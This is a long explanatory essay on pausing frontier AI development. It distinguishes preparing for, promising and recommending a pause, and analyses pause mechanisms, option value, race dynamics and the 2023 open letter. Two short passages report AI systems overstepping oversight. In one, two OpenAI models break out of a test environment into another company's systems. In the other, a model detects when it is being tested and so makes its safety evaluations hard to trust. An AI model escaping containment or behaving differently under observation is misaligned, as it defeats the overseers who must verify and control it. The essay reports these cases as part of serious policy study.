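# Preparing for a Pause in AI Development Versus Calling for One

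## Preparing, promising and recommending: three positions on a pause

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to the training or internal use of more capable AI models, by one company or by many. People have debated the idea in public since at least 2023, and until recently its advocates were mostly outside the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by the summer of 2026, a campaign once led by sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres was winning over co-founders and chief scientists of the leading AI companies.

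Many of these newcomers do not want a pause, or do not want one yet. They first want the means to carry one out: ways to check who is training what, legal room for rival companies to coordinate, and some understanding between governments. Others have promised to stop if a particular danger appears. Opponents of a pause often interpret such statements as calls for one, while some advocates see them as a way to avoid calling for one.

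### Who would stop, and what they would stop

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2026 the main American ones are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind. The group is small enough for its leaders to change position together in a day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace for their models within nine hours on 12 September.

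A new model begins with pretraining, an expensive first stage in which it acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. The company's own staff then use it, sometimes for months before any customer does, and release to the public comes last. A developer can hold back at any of these points, and Anthropic did so at each of them in 2026:

- It put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although smaller research runs continued, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted.
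- It adopted an experimental waiting period, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable.
- It held its Mythos model back from February to June, by the account of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes.

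Release is the stage of AI development that matters least to people worried about speed, although it is the one the public notices, because an unreleased model can still write the code for its successor. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems improve the next generation of AI systems. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company had not reached the full form, though by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He was using the term for the partial process, so the two statements are compatible, but a reader who misses the difference will wrongly conclude that a distant danger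 in June had become a present one by September.

Some outside evidence supports the partial process. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. METR's researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

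Unlike a pause, a slowdown deliberately reduces the speed of capability gains without stopping development. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, likened the mood of August 2026 to the yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He added that the AI companies had no formal agreement of this kind. The yellow flag works because it binds every driver at once and preserves their order, and an AI company cannot arrange either condition by itself.

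"Pacing" is the newest and loosest of the terms. It spread in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for it. It means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI progress, which covers slowdowns and, for some users, pauses. Amodei's September essay specifies that pacing does not mean halting model training, and his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet the legislation he outlined in the November essay would, as WPXI reported, block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and this would amount to a pause for the companies developing them.

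His own company's six-week delay raises the same difficulty. Amodei calls it a delay, while the forum user StanislavKrym (2026) called it a pause in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. By the definition above, "pause" is the better word, though this one covers only one developer and one training run, unlike the general stop that Amodei rejects.

### Why a developer fears stopping alone

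Leads at the frontier are short. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months and the rival carries on, a six-week pause would use up half of that lead, and a six-month pause would leave the company about three months behind.

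The company loses money, since customers and investors follow the best model, and it loses influence. Amodei argues that a safety-minded company does more to pull the rest of the industry towards better practices when it is in the lead. American companies and officials also fear that a halt at home would give China the lead. Favaro and Clark concede that one laboratory could pause immediately, but they expect this would change only who is in front and leave the race otherwise the same.

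Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If two AI companies both slow down, both are safer and neither loses ground. But a company that slows down alone falls behind and the danger remains, so each keeps going.

Comparing the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma may be too gloomy. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep training even if it knew that every rival had stopped, because it would then gain the most by continuing. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did so. If they are right about Anthropic and its rivals feel the same, the companies are in an assurance game, where each prefers stopping together to racing and keeps racing only because it doubts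 the others will stop. Good verification might then be enough, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody must also penalize cheating enough to deter it. Nobody has yet tested which game the companies are playing.

Companies may also overestimate how much a modest delay would hurt them. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day that Amodei announced the six weeks. That is weak evidence, because Anthropic joined the global stock indexes run by MSCI when trading ended that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy its shares. Tech Trenches declined to attribute any share of the rise to the essay. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, goes further and argues that every laboratory would gain by moving effort from capabilities to safety, even if it made somewhat less raw progress. If he is right, the fear applies much less to short stops than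 to long ones.

### Three acts that can come apart

Preparing for a pause in AI development, promising to pause under certain conditions, and recommending a pause now are separate positions. They differ in the same way as a fire drill, a promise to leave when the alarm sounds, and an order to leave now. Someone can organise a drill without believing that the building is on fire, and the people who take part haven't promised to do anything in a real fire. A tenant can promise to leave when the alarm sounds even if the building has never held a drill and the stairwell door may be locked. A fire officer can order people out of a building where nobody has practised or promised anything, and they will have to get out as best they can.

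The drill corresponds to preparation, which is building the technical, legal and diplomatic means for a pause or slowdown without deciding to use them. In a statement thezvi quotes, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, says he does not know whether or when it may be necessary to slow AI development, but he thinks it negligent to have no plan for doing so. Such a plan requires legal work because competitors who agree to hold back a product may run into antitrust law. For this sort of reason, Amodei expects that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

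A conditional commitment is a promise to pause or slow down if stated conditions are met. In its safety policy, OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the risk level it calls "critical" until it can build better controls, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Such promises vary in strength. Favaro and Clark wrote only that Anthropic "expects" to pause if others do, which is closer to a prediction than a promise. Amodei's November essay says more firmly that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but that condition depends on the company's own judgment.

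A recommendation is a claim that a pause or slowdown should happen now or by a given date. Amodei made one in September, when he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. So a person can recommend a slowdown but reject a pause. A much stronger recommendation came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its Statement on Superintelligence, quoted in the reference page *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold. The signatories asked for the ban before anyone had built the means to enforce it.

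Preparing for a pause, promising one and recommending one can be done separately, but people sometimes combine them. Amodei's September essay recommends a slowdown and also commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, whose work would help to verify one. Readers also conflate the acts. When Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", which treats support for having the option as a recommendation to use it. Axios later described the same text as a call for a pause mechanism, and Scientific American took it to mean that companies should be ready to slow down. These two readings are closer to the text, though a reader may still wonder why a company would ask for an option that it never expected to want.

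### What a usable pause needs

Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and that each party must be able to verify that the others have stopped. Their list needs one addition, because two companies could both claim to have paused when one had halted its training runs and the other had merely postponed a product launch. A usable pause therefore has five parts:

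1. A trigger, meaning the event or measurement that sets the pause off.
2. A scope, which says who stops and what work they stop.
3. Verification, which is a way of checking that a party has in fact stopped or slowed as it promised.
4. Someone who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the pause may end.
5. A rule for lifting it.

Most pauses promised, proposed or carried out so far lack at least one of these. OpenAI's pledge has a trigger, the critical level, but events in July 2026 showed how much depends on who judges whether it has been reached. Two of the company's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the critical level. At the end of that month OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, and the pledge gave the outside experts no way to settle the question.

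Anthropic's November delay has a fairly clear scope, since it covers the pretraining of one model but not smaller research. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern of one, prompted it. The delay is weaker on verification and on who decides when to resume. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone judges when its security and alignment work is good enough to resume. The objection about judgement seems right, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and he names no other judge. The objection about verification is a little weaker, because Anthropic had by then begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees, who could check a training schedule if their remit included it.

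The Statement on Superintelligence has a different flaw. It says the ban should last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, but it doesn't say who would judge whether the consensus is broad enough. Experts disagree widely about AI, so the choice of judge could decide how long the ban lasts.

Filling in all five parts would not settle whether anyone should pause now. Governments could agree on every detail and file the plan away, as a building manager files an evacuation route. When, if ever, does preparing for a pause, or promising one under certain conditions, amount to recommending one?

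The three positions can be hard to separate in practice. If someone promises to pause at a trigger set so low that events have already met it, the promise amounts to a recommendation to pause now. Other promises may never take effect. Some include a reciprocity condition, which makes one party's pause depend on rivals pausing too, and Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June statement on the ground that at least one rival would always refuse. Preparation raises a separate doubt, because building the means to stop may itself make a stop more likely.

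## Why prepare early, and does a ready pause become a likely one?

The case for preparing early begins with irreversible decisions. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, thieves may copy it or the company may lose control of it, and no later policy will undo that. A company that waits can usually still train the same model a year later. Waiting therefore has a value, while evidence about the danger is still coming in, that an ordinary comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out.

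### The value of being able to wait

Economists first made this argument about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that could not be restored once built on, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD credits the idea to both papers and calls the extra value "quasi-option value". It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more before acting.

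As an example with invented numbers, suppose developing a valley pays 10, while preserving it will turn out to be worth either 16 or nothing, with equal odds. The owner will find out which in a year. An owner who must decide today should develop, since preserving is worth 8 on average. An owner who can wait will preserve the valley if that proves valuable and develop it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 13 on average, or 12 if the delay costs 1, which is more than the 10 from developing today.

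Applied directly to AI, this is an argument for postponing the irreversible step, and so for a pause of some kind. The same reasoning supports preparing for a pause. The valley's owner can wait by doing nothing, but no company or government can yet halt all frontier AI development, so someone has to build the ability to pause before anyone can use it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed this kind of preparation in January 2025. In a passage that Windows Central quoted, he said the goal would be the capability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one or two years at a critical period.

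Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That assumption fits AI badly. Researchers learned much of what they know about dangerous AI behaviour by building capable models and testing them, so a pause may slow the learning that was supposed to justify it. This objection largely doesn't apply to preparing for a pause, because development and the learning it produces continue in the meantime.

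Preparation has to start early because the period when a pause would be useful may be short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that has promised to keep risk under a ceiling and to finish before its lead runs out. In this model, a useful pause must begin before the developer breaches the ceiling, last long enough for safety research to protect the work that follows, and end within the lead. A government that starts drafting inspection rules only after a warning will probably not have them ready before the breach. Verification tools also take time to develop. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and warns that some are not ready for use.

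Some people who want a halt now think the option will be gone before anyone recognises the moment to use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, argues that governments should not wait and pause later, because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will acquire dangerous capabilities, and because AI that automates AI research could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for restrictions on hardware.

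Later evidence supports the worry about prediction. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected around half the time that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in those tests hard to interpret. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants only to prepare for a pause. Cautious triggers would help, but a sufficiently cautious trigger would start the pause immediately.

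### What preparation has to be worth

Someone who does not want a pause today can still ask whether it pays to be ready for one. Call a pause warranted if it would do more good than harm. The net value of preparing, compared with not preparing, is then

V = p·Δd·B − (1−p)·Δf·K − c

where:

- p is the chance that a pause will be warranted;
- Δd is the amount by which preparation raises the chance of pausing when a pause is warranted;
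- Δf is the amount by which preparation raises the chance of pausing when a pause is not warranted;
- B is the benefit of a warranted pause;
- K is the cost of an unwarranted one;
- c is the cost of the preparation itself.

An investor who buys a financial option can lose no more than its price, since nobody can make him exercise it at a loss. People who support preparing for a pause lack this protection, because others will often decide whether to use the preparations and may decide wrongly. The term with K accounts for this risk.

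With the invented values p = 0.2, Δd = 0.5, B = 90, K = 10 and c = 1, the expected gain from a warranted pause is 0.2 × 0.5 × 90 = 9, and the expected loss from an unwarranted one is 0.8 × Δf × 10 = 8Δf. Subtracting that loss and c from the gain gives V = 8 − 8Δf. Since Δf cannot exceed 1, V cannot be negative, so with these values preparation does not lose value in expectation even if it makes an unwarranted pause certain.

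If B and K are both 50 and the other values stay the same, the gain falls to 5 and the loss rises to 40Δf, so V = 4 − 40Δf, which is zero at Δf = 0.10. The preparations then do net harm if they raise the chance of an unwarranted pause by more than ten percentage points. The change in K matters more than the change in B. Raising K to 50 while B stays at 90 puts the break-even point at Δf = 0.20, while lowering B to 50 with K still at 10 puts it at 0.50.

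Two people can therefore agree on how likely a real emergency is and how much preparation would help in one, but still disagree about whether to prepare because they disagree about K and Δf.

Those who think K is small can point out, as Rodriguez does, that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could go on using the present ones. One argument that K is large comes from *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an opinion piece of August 2026, which gives the example of a cancer patient who would go without treatment because AI development had slowed. Another is that a pause can reduce safety. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of two rival countries, notes that installed computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a laboratory that resumes has more of it at each later level of capability than it would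 have had without the pause. In Gan's simulations, some rules that slow only the leading country lower its own risk of catastrophe but raise the world's, because the follower catches up when both are at a high level of capability. An unwarranted pause of that sort could do far more harm than the loss of some revenue.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about K. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse.

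### How a first step makes the next one cheaper

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, gives critics of preparation their best account of why Δf might be large. Volokh defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case in which a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will later make a decision you oppose. The two decisions need not be similar, and a clear line between them doesn't protect you if others will choose to draw the line elsewhere.

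Volokh's simplest mechanism is that one policy can make the next one cheaper to carry out. Confiscating guns is expensive when the government does not know who owns them. A register makes the searches cheaper and may also make them lawful, because an entry can give the police grounds for a warrant. Volokh notes that confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though he grants that nobody can be sure the registers helped cause it.

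He shows with a simplified example of a vote that this can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20% of the public oppose street cameras altogether, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. Three in ten of those who want cameras, with or without face recognition, would vote no because of the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% and fails, while a proposal for cameras alone gets 56% and passes. A few years later, the cameras are already paid for, so expense is no longer an objection and face recognition passes with 60%. By voting for cameras, people who wanted them without face recognition helped bring about the result they liked least.

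A register of AI chips could lead to a pause in the same way that cameras could lead to face recognition. Some officials oppose a pause mainly because they think it is impractical, and a working inspection system would remove that objection. Volokh describes other mechanisms that would have a similar effect. Running a small programme gives a government experience, which makes a large one look less risky, and a victory for one side can give it momentum for the next. He also thinks it can be rational to be wary of a modest proposal because of who is making it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is formally only a plan for preparation, and the paper states that it does not assume the political will for a pause. But Joep Meindertsma, who co-wrote it, gives his affiliation as PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, and critics can reasonably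 take that into account.

Preparation is useful in an emergency because it makes a pause easier, so its advocates cannot deny that it also makes a pause more likely. They can argue that good preparation is selective, raising Δd a great deal and Δf very little. They can also argue that Δf might be negative. After a frightening incident, a government with no way to measure the danger may stop everything, while one with inspectors and agreed thresholds could find that the threshold was still some way off.

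Volokh proposes binding the later decision in advance. If courts firmly protected some right to own guns, voters who feared confiscation could support a register with less worry. For AI, the law that created a register could also require a separate vote and a published finding that the trigger has occurred before any pause, and make the pause expire after a fixed time. These limits would delay a warranted pause too. If they cut Δf from 0.10 to 0.04 and Δd from 0.5 to 0.4 in the second example above, V rises from zero to 1.4, so the limits are worth having with those numbers. But limits that stopped every pause would leave only the cost c.

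Refusing all preparation also has a drawback, which Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency: a measure that most people think good on its merits fails because enough of them fear what it will lead to. It is hard to say how much weight this deserves for AI, because nobody has measured Δf and his historical examples concern domestic laws, where one legislature could take both steps. An international pause would need several governments to take the second step together, which should make preparation much less likely to lead to a pause.

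### Faster development, and powers that outlast their purpose

Another worry is that being ready to pause makes people careless. A regulator or a board might approve a risky training run because someone could still call a pause later. The preparations would then raise p, the chance that a pause is needed.

The formula leaves out this drawback because it assumes that a danger is equally likely whether or not anyone prepares. Taken naively, it even counts the drawback as a benefit, since V rises with p. To include the carelessness, suppose that a danger does 100 units of harm if nobody pauses, that a pause prevents 90 of them, and that preparation raises the chance of pausing from 0.1 to 0.6. With the preparations in place, each danger still does 46 units of harm on average. In the first example, with no unwarranted pauses, preparing was worth 8. If it also raises p from 0.2 to 0.3, it is worth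 only 3.4, and it becomes worthless once p reaches about 0.37.

Whether an available pause would have so large an effect depends on what is restraining developers now. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between zero and a maximum. When the firms race, both already develop at the maximum speed, so the prospect of a later pause could not make them go faster. If real companies are in that position, there is little reason to worry that an available pause would speed them up. There is more reason to worry if caution is slowing them down, for instance if a company would hold back a training run when it had no other safeguard to rely on. The natural safeguard is not to treat an untested pause as a reason to take more risk, much as an engineer would not put a heavier load on a bridge because an ambulance was standing by.

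Critics also object to the tools for enforcing a pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues would restrict the computing power available for training by having governments register chips, track them through the supply chain and check buyers' identities. They also suggest hardware that can be shut down remotely when a cluster exceeds a set size. Scher's list of ways to restrict research includes search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Much of this would have to run for years before any pause. Even if a pause never comes, an inspector can leak a trade secret, and an official can misuse a list of who owns computing power. *A Faction of AI Leaders* also objects to the discretion a committee would have in deciding what pace is acceptable.

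In the formula, these harms count towards c, which covers more than research spending. In the second example with Δf at 0.05, preparation is worth 2 when c is 1 and becomes a net loss when c exceeds 3. The reply is to prefer the least intrusive tools that would work, and Scher concedes that some of his 28 may turn out to be undesirable. Governments can also consider verification research separately from its use, since designing a tamper-proof chip threatens nobody's privacy, even if requiring one in every data centre might.

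*A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify an agreement with China, so only the United States would slow down. If so, Δd would be close to zero for any pause that needs China, and preparation would have only downsides. Verification is a real difficulty, but the conclusion is too quick. As Gan recalls, the United States and the Soviet Union limited strategic arms and worked out ways to check the limits. Research on verification is meant partly to find out whether anyone can do the same for AI.

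### "I will if you will"

Each company and government will decide whether to pause partly by guessing what its rivals will do, but the argument so far has treated a pause as a single party's decision. The employees who signed the July letter say that no company can slow down alone, which the investor David Sacks disputes. Two tables show how this disagreement affects each company's choice. The payoffs are invented, and each cell gives company A's payoff first and company B's second.

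In the first, a company that races while its rival pauses gets 3.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is the assurance game described earlier. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will pause. Pausing is worth 4q to A, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1−q), or 2 + q, so pausing is better when q exceeds 2/3. The offer "I will if you will" can help in such a game. If A can see what B is doing and can resume at once, the offer brings A 4 when B accepts and about 2 when B refuses, so A risks almost nothing by making it.

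In the second table, racing alone pays 5.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now worth 2 + 3q to A, which is more than 4q for any q. This is the true prisoner's dilemma, and a promise is no longer enough, because each side would like to accept the offer and then cheat. But if B detects cheating with probability m and responds by racing too, early enough to reduce the cheat's payoff to 2, cheating pays 5 − 3m on average, which is less than 4 once m exceeds 1/3. Monitoring therefore does not have to be perfect, although both companies racing also remains a stable outcome.

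Researchers disagree about which table is closer to the truth, largely because they include different things in the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI arms race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which whoever pauses alone loses security. But its formula for security includes only a country's own capability and its rival's. It has no term for a catastrophe that would hit both, which helps explain why racing comes out ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes one. In its model, which has not been peer-reviewed, two states choose between pausing safely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider the catastrophe bad enough, each pauses in its own interest. If they consider it less serious, and especially if their capabilities are nearly equal, both race. Between these extremes, some cases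 resemble the first table, where the states need trust, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it.

Fudenberg and Koh get a similar pattern for firms that care only about profit. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium (an outcome where neither firm gains by changing course alone). At moderate risk, racing and restraint can both be equilibria, and at high risk, racing is no longer one. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models' capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. The companies' position can thus change from the second table to the first as they come to see more danger or learn more about each other's work.

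The timing of the response matters as much as the chance of detection, and it is the main subject of Gan's paper. In his example, a follower that is six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because its early progress comes mostly from learning the leader's methods, and it has less left to learn as it closes in. This catch-up time shrinks during the pause, because growing computing power would let a secret project reach the leader's level sooner. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the limit moves to month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement is worthwhile even at the start. These figures come from a scenario with assumed payoffs, so the dates mean little. The sensitivity to the cost of monitoring is more informative, because early research could lower that cost. Without that research,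 countries might be unable to agree on a pause, however much it was needed.

Someone who sincerely says "I will if you will" about pausing today, offering to pause if every rival does, must think that a joint pause today is better than a joint race (the preference for 4 over 2 in the tables). An offer to pause together after a stated trigger does not imply that view.

### Three tests

Three questions help to separate preparation from recommendation in particular cases.

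A statement counts as a recommendation only if it sets a time for stopping or slowing down. In the sentence that Reece (2026) quotes, the July 2026 letter says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". On its own, that sentence supports having the option and leaves open whether anyone should use it. *A Faction of AI Leaders* takes the letter's phrase "deliberately pace" to mean simply "slow down", so whether the letter recommends a slowdown can depend on which sentence a reader picks.

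One test of whether a proposal to prepare for a pause is a disguised recommendation to pause is whether someone who opposes a pause today could consistently support it. Such a person could support a register of chips, or a treaty whose trigger lies well ahead. They could not support a halt that lasts until the register is ready, since that stops development today. Nor could they sincerely join an offer to stop at once if all rivals do, unless they are counting on a refusal. The test does not extend to people who would reject a pause whatever the evidence. They have no use for preparation, so their refusal is not evidence that a proposal is a disguised recommendation.

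Whether a proposal makes an unwarranted pause more likely is a question about Δf. The answer depends on who could order the pause, what they would have to show first, and whether it would end without a further decision, not on the wording of a statement. A proposal may be neutral about pausing today and still make an unwarranted pause more likely, for example by creating a remote shut-off that a single official could use without any finding of danger. An opponent of a pause would have good reason to vote against that proposal, but would be wrong to say that its designer had called for a pause.

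## The 2023 moratorium letter and the case for conditional pauses instead

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, brought the idea of pausing AI development to a wide public. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include all the key companies and be open to outside checking. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

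The 2023 letter recommended an immediate pause. Its signatories also asked for preparation, including new regulators, auditing, and tracking of large pools of computing power, but they wanted the companies to stop first and everyone to prepare during the pause.

The letter gave little detail about how a pause would work. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that it did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Two days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the total computation used in a training run. It also conceded that the new rules and institutions would take longer than six months to build. That left the end of the pause unclear, since the companies might resume training after six months with most of the work undone.

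The companies did not pause. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* records that governments began to treat AI as more urgent, while the companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure. Amodei still maintained in September 2026 that a pause would have made little sense in 2023.

### What a signature meant

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it came out, and the institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signatories for their reasons. The two MIT students emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 signatories in person. The study was coursework and has not been peer-reviewed, and the students warn that their sample is very small and biased.

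Almost none of the 37 interviewees had signed with much hope that a six-month pause would happen, and more than a few thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. In a summary for Communications of the ACM, the students wrote that many "neither anticipated nor advocated for a pause". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. The interviewees shared a belief that companies were developing AI too fast. They hoped the letter would give cautious companies a justification for slowing down, push regulators to act and make the public pay attention.

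A signatory who didn't expect a pause may still have wanted one, just as a trade union can sincerely demand a pay rise that it expects the employer to refuse. Not advocating a pause is much stronger evidence that a signatory didn't want one. Three people who signed the letter held different views on this. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics, thought it would be wise to step back and let everybody breathe, so he advocated a pause whatever he thought of its chances. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, a software researcher, went further than the letter and thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 at all.

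The letter therefore recommended a pause, but a signature on it is only weak evidence that the signatory recommended one. It is hard to say how weak, because only about a quarter of the people the students emailed took part, and those with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. The institute never claimed that everyone agreed. It said that its staff had written the letter in consultation with a few experts, and that the other signatories first learned of it when asked to sign.

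Signatories who disagreed with the text still bear some responsibility for how people read it. Baeza-Yates signed because he expected the prominent names to give the letter public impact. They did, and people read it as a demand to stop. A journalist who reported that thousands of people had called for a pause described the document accurately, even if some signatories would have objected.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

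In September 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) proposed an alternative in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Developers would decide in advance which capabilities would require them to stop, and continue until they reached them. An RSP is an early form of what people now call a frontier safety policy. It specifies which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing without better ones would be too dangerous.

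METR wanted such a policy to cover five things:

- **Limits:** the test results that would show it was unsafe to continue.
- **Protections:** the safeguards on which the developer's claim to be safe depends.
- **Evaluation:** procedures for catching early signs that a model is approaching a limit.
- **Response:** a readiness to pause if a model passes a limit before the protections are good enough.
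- **Accountability:** ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its commitments, and rules against changing them hastily or in secret.

In METR's example, a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer could not prevent users from getting this help, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy, it would secure them as well as it could and build no more models with such capabilities until its security improved. METR thought that AI able to automate AI research might require protections far beyond anything available, and that a policy might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

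METR hoped its proposal for conditional pauses would attract both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests worked, development would stop where they showed danger and continue where they did not. Someone who opposed a pause in 2023 could consistently support this, so the proposal was not a disguised call for one. It depended heavily on the tests, though, and METR admitted that the science behind them was very new. METR also suggested that developers allow themselves an exception if a rival's work posed an unacceptable risk and every other remedy had failed. A developer might then continue, but it should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe.

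### Three supporters and their views of a pause

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023) argued for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) over a moratorium. Hubinger was a researcher at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP, the only one any company had published at the time. He thought that campaigning for a pause was good because it built public support for regulation, but that the campaigners had no coherent policy to offer. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and so should campaign to put that condition into RSPs. He also thought it was easier to win a promise about future models than a sacrifice today.

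Hubinger claimed that nobody liked the six-month proposal. The interviews with signatories give him some support, but one commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* replied that he was very willing to defend the proposal. Another wrote that work should resume once scientists understood how to build very capable AI without a large risk of extinction, and that nobody could yet turn this into a test. Hubinger's own plan also lacked safety tests for the most dangerous models, because he believed that researchers could reliably test what a model was capable of doing, but not what it would try to do. He wanted RSPs to leave an explicit blank where those tests would go.

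He also does not address when to stop. Two people can agree on the condition for resuming work and disagree about whether companies should already have stopped. Under an RSP, development continues until a test finds danger. A defender of the letter, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *RSPs are pauses done right*, wrote that the letter would instead stop development until someone had shown outside organisations that it was safe to proceed. The defender added that a company pausing on its own judgement would face the same competitive pressure to resume that had made it race.

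Hubinger expected governments to turn the companies' promises into binding rules, and much of his case depended on their doing so. In early 2025, one reader thought his title was wrong for voluntary policies but perhaps roughly right for policies backed by international regulation. Hubinger replied that government action had been the second step of his plan. Governments have mostly not taken that step, and Anthropic later withdrew its own pledge to pause.

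Holden Karnofsky was more sympathetic to an immediate pause. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause at once. Governments would halt general improvements in AI capabilities, the building of the most useful hardware, and research on better algorithms. They would then allow only small steps forward, with further pauses between them, possibly for decades.

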